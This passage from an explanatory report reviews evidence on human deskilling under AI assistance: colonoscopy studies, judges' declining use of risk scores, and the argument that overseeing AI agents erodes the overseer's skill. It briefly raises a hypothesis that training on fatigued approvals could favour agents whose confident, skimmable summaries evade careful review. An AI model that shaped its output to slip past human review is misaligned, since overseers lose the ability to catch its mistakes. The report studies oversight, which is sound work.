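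The county extended the tool to all eligible defendants four years before the researchers reported their final results. This treated everyone the same, but it expanded the tool's use before anyone knew whether it worked. An organisation should decide before a trial starts what evidence would lead it to extend, change or withdraw the AI. Otherwise, it may withhold the AI's advice from some people during the trial and then ignore the results.

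To reduce the risk, the Leipzig hospital obtained approval from an ethics board and consent from families, and it let junior doctors call a senior colleague at any time. The next-day review would also usually catch a missed fracture. A benefits office could protect claimants in a similar way by having a second officer check every denial made without advice before the letter goes out. The office would have to record the first officer's decision before the check, or the second officer's corrections would hide the effect it was trying to measure. It should also leave out urgent claims, such as those from people about to lose their homes.

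When an office can't train everyone at once, it can choose at random which officers start first. Some claimants would have to wait for AI-assisted decisions anyway, so randomizing the order deprives them of very little. It is harder to justify keeping some officers off the AI once it has been shown to help. The office could then switch to short periods without AI, which also let officers practice for days when the system fails.

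## What has been observed as people work with AI for months and years

The most direct evidence on whether people lose skill while working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist steers a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, because a higher rate goes with better cancer prevention. Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has, so a falling rate could mean that endoscopists are missing more or that their patients have fewer.

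Long studies of people working with AI are unusual. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which reports three months of research into oversight work, notes that researchers typically study people and AI in short laboratory experiments.

### Poland: fewer adenomas on days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After the launch, as part of a randomised trial, the software switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the launch with those from AI-free days in the three months after it, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the launch, when endoscopists were still getting used to the software.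 The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the launch (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London calling this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

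However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that weren't recorded, since the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of patients. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

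The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Endoscopists using it found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%), compared with 28.4% without AI before the launch. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the endoscopists had become worse only at working alone, and the AI had helped as much as in those trials, the AI-assisted rate should have been well above 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would explain why the rates after the launch were low both with and without AI, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

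If the loss is real, it also affects how to read those trials. Within the same period, AI appears to add 2.9 points (25.3% with it, 22.4% without). But the AI-assisted rate is 3.1 points lower than the rate in the months before the launch. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated its benefit because the endoscopists in their control groups had already got used to working with AI.

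The fall was also very uneven:

| Centre | Before the launch | After it, on AI-free days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without Centre 3, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the worst centre after seeing the results is a little unfair, and the rate did fall at all four. But the fall was close to zero at one centre and 12 percentage points at another, so it probably depends on something besides the software.

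### What critics made of it

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a less alarming reading, which they call skill reallocation, in a letter to the journal under the same title as the study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. An endoscopist might watch less closely for small growths but take more care to view the whole bowel lining.

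The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, fits this reading because it barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before the launch to 0.063 after it. But these growths are rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half. The study also didn't measure anything the endoscopists might have started doing better, so there is no direct evidence that they shifted their attention to anything useful.

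The letter by van de Sande and colleagues recommends tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In a reply printed with it, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly describes the finding as a signal from a single before-and-after study.

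### Norway: no lasting change after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied what happens when people stop using the AI. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. They performed 5,013 examinations in the trial.

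The measure was the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, whether or not it is an adenoma.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
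| Experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The less experienced endoscopists found polyps more often while they had the AI (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced ones did not. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its baseline.

The rate for the seven less experienced endoscopists rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, yet the odds ratio was only 1.03, because the share of examinations each of them did changed. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. If all seven had kept their first-phase rates, the group's final rate would still have been about 35.8%. The trial's statistical model adjusts for differences between endoscopists, so it removes most of this apparent gain.

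### What the Norwegian result leaves open

For the experienced group, an odds ratio between 0.76 and 1.12 means that a rate of 28.3% could have become anything from about 23% to 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, an odds ratio of 0.70 before adjusting for patients, is just outside that range. The range does include a loss of five points, which would mean about 50 more examinations in every 1,000 in which the endoscopist finds no polyp of that size. For the less experienced group, the range is about 27% to 39%, so a substantial loss or a substantial gain is possible.

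A short-lived drop could also escape notice. Suppose the experienced endoscopists' rate was six points lower for the first fifth of the final phase and then recovered completely. That would lower the average for the whole phase by only 1.2 points. The observed fall was 1.1 points, which could just as easily be due to chance.

The odds ratios for the last phase also don't adjust for differences between patients. The median age of the less experienced endoscopists' patients rose from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 25.8% to 15.1%. Both changes make polyps more likely, so they could have hidden a small loss of skill. Learning could have hidden one too, because this group's last-phase examinations took place on average 17 months after those in the first phase, and most people at that stage of their careers expect to improve.

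The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between these odds ratios about 8% of the time. They also measured different things:

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When they worked without AI | On AI-free days, while using AI on other days | After they had stopped using AI |
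| AI-assisted examinations per person | About 40, plus some in the start-up period | About 180 for experienced endoscopists, 90 for the others |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more, by the endoscopist's own estimate |
| Patients with inflammatory bowel disease | Excluded | Included |
| Main rival explanation | Suspension of the screening programme | Learning over time |

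Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference, and that the effect appears while people are using AI and fades after they stop. The small amount of exposure in Poland supports this. About forty examinations with AI seem too few to erode a skill built over 27 years, but they might be enough to change how hard somebody concentrates. Budzyń and colleagues think their endoscopists may have become less motivated and less focused when working alone. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the Polish result reflects a change in attention rather than deskilling.

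Polyp size may also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If the Polish endoscopists came to rely on the AI mainly for tiny polyps, the Norwegian measure would miss most of the loss, because it excludes anything under 5 mm. The measure also relies on endoscopists to estimate size by eye, so one who gradually starts to call 4 mm polyps 5 mm will appear to find more.

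### Three years in Japan

In a Japanese study, endoscopists used AI for some examinations and not others over the same three years, an arrangement closer to the Polish one. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, rather than randomising them.

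Endoscopists whose earlier detection rate was at least 25% kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with lower rates showed no significant change. If using AI on some patients generally made endoscopists careless with others, their unassisted rates should have fallen, so the study is evidence against such an effect. It can't show that the AI caused the improvement, however. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, people can improve for many reasons in three years, and a larger gain from practice could hide a loss from AI.

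### Judges who stopped following the score

Reliance can also decline over time. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave its judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The score was a simple total of points for facts such as age and criminal record, and did not involve modern AI. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the person out of jail and prison.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured how an algorithm's recommendation influenced sentencing by comparing people whose risk scores were just below and just above the cut-off. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference in their sentences would come from the recommendation. People just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

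Stevenson and Doleac then repeated the comparison for successive two-year periods. The difference in sentences was largest in the first period, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, smaller in the next, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later ones. The share of low-risk people whom judges kept out of jail and prison also fell, from 45–50% in the early years of the data, which run from 1998 to 2017, to 35–40% in the later years.

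The researchers suggest that training and novelty may have drawn judges' attention to the score at first, or that judges may have tried it and found it didn't help. Turnover is another possibility, because statewide figures can't separate judges who changed their minds from new judges who never used the score much.

The decline in use doesn't mean sentencing got worse. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending in the first place. Judges also had their own reasons for departing from the scores. The scores treated youth as a risk, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. Among people with similar scores and sentencing guidelines, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison.

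Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, and releases rose slightly, but these changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. A study that ended in the law's first year would have given a misleading picture of its long-term effect.

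The benefits office could use the Virginia method. Its AI recommends denial when the estimated chance of ineligibility is above 70%, so the office can compare claims at 68–70% with claims at 70–72%. Suppose officers deny 35% of the claims just below the line and 60% of those just above it. Most of that 25-point gap must come from the recommendation. If the gap shrinks to 10 points the following year, officers are giving the recommendation less weight. The office doesn't need to know which claims were decided correctly, and a change in case mix would usually affect both sides of the line. But it would need to collect data over a long period, because with 20 claims a month on each side, a monthly gap would typically be off by 15 points and a yearly one by about 4.

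### Reports from people who write software

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one programmer said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Others said that they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, and sometimes accepted low-stakes work without much review, which may be a sensible use of time. These self-reports are weak evidence of a change in skill because nobody tested the participants before they started using AI. Some participants also described lapses in oversight that they hadn't noticed at the time, and the interviews would miss any lapses they never noticed.

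The company whose 802 developers doubled their output has better records. The share of code changes reviewed by people there fell over about ten months, but their heavier workload and the new automated reviewer may explain this, without any loss of ability.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes a much broader claim, summed up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them.

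The argument starts from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are when it fails. To oversee an agent, a person needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and judge its plans critically. These skills all take practice, and the agent takes away the chances to practise them. Most of its requests are harmless, so approving them becomes routine. When a rare request should be refused, the person reviewing it is out of practice and no longer paying attention.

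Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review even harder. None of the field studies described here tested this potential loop.

The Polish study is part of their evidence for loss of skill, alongside self-reports, laboratory work on automation and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot. Together with the other field studies, it supports the narrower claim that unassisted performance may drop while people are using AI, at least in some workplaces. The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss, although it could have missed a moderate one. Some of the Japanese endoscopists got better. In Virginia and Kentucky, judges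 relied on the tool less as time went on.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the documents a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while it is working. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The tasks do differ, which limits what the colonoscopy evidence can show about agents either way. An endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and looks at every part of the bowel. Somebody who approves an agent's commands may do none of the underlying work, so their skills could fade faster than was seen in Poland or Norway.

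The colonoscopy studies all measured how well people work without AI, not how well they catch an AI's mistakes, which is the ability that oversight depends on most. The trial in which programmers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session comes closer to measuring that ability, but it covered only single sessions. The claim that months of oversight make people worse at it is plausible but still needs a direct test.

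The proposed remedies need testing too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend much the same. But the Polish endoscopists already worked that way. They did 47% of their examinations without AI after the launch, and their unassisted detection rate still fell. If the fall was a real effect of AI, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. Practice might help more if people learned afterwards what they had missed, or if they had longer breaks from the AI, as in Norway.

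A benefits office could look for such a change among its own officers if it began testing them before introducing the AI. It could start with planted claims without advice, add some with wrong advice after the launch, and repeat both tests every six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the officers' unassisted error rate from January's 14% to 20%, the office would need about 610 unassisted test decisions each time, or roughly 30 per officer. If the rate had risen, it could have some officers work without the AI for a month, then test them again to see whether their skill came back.
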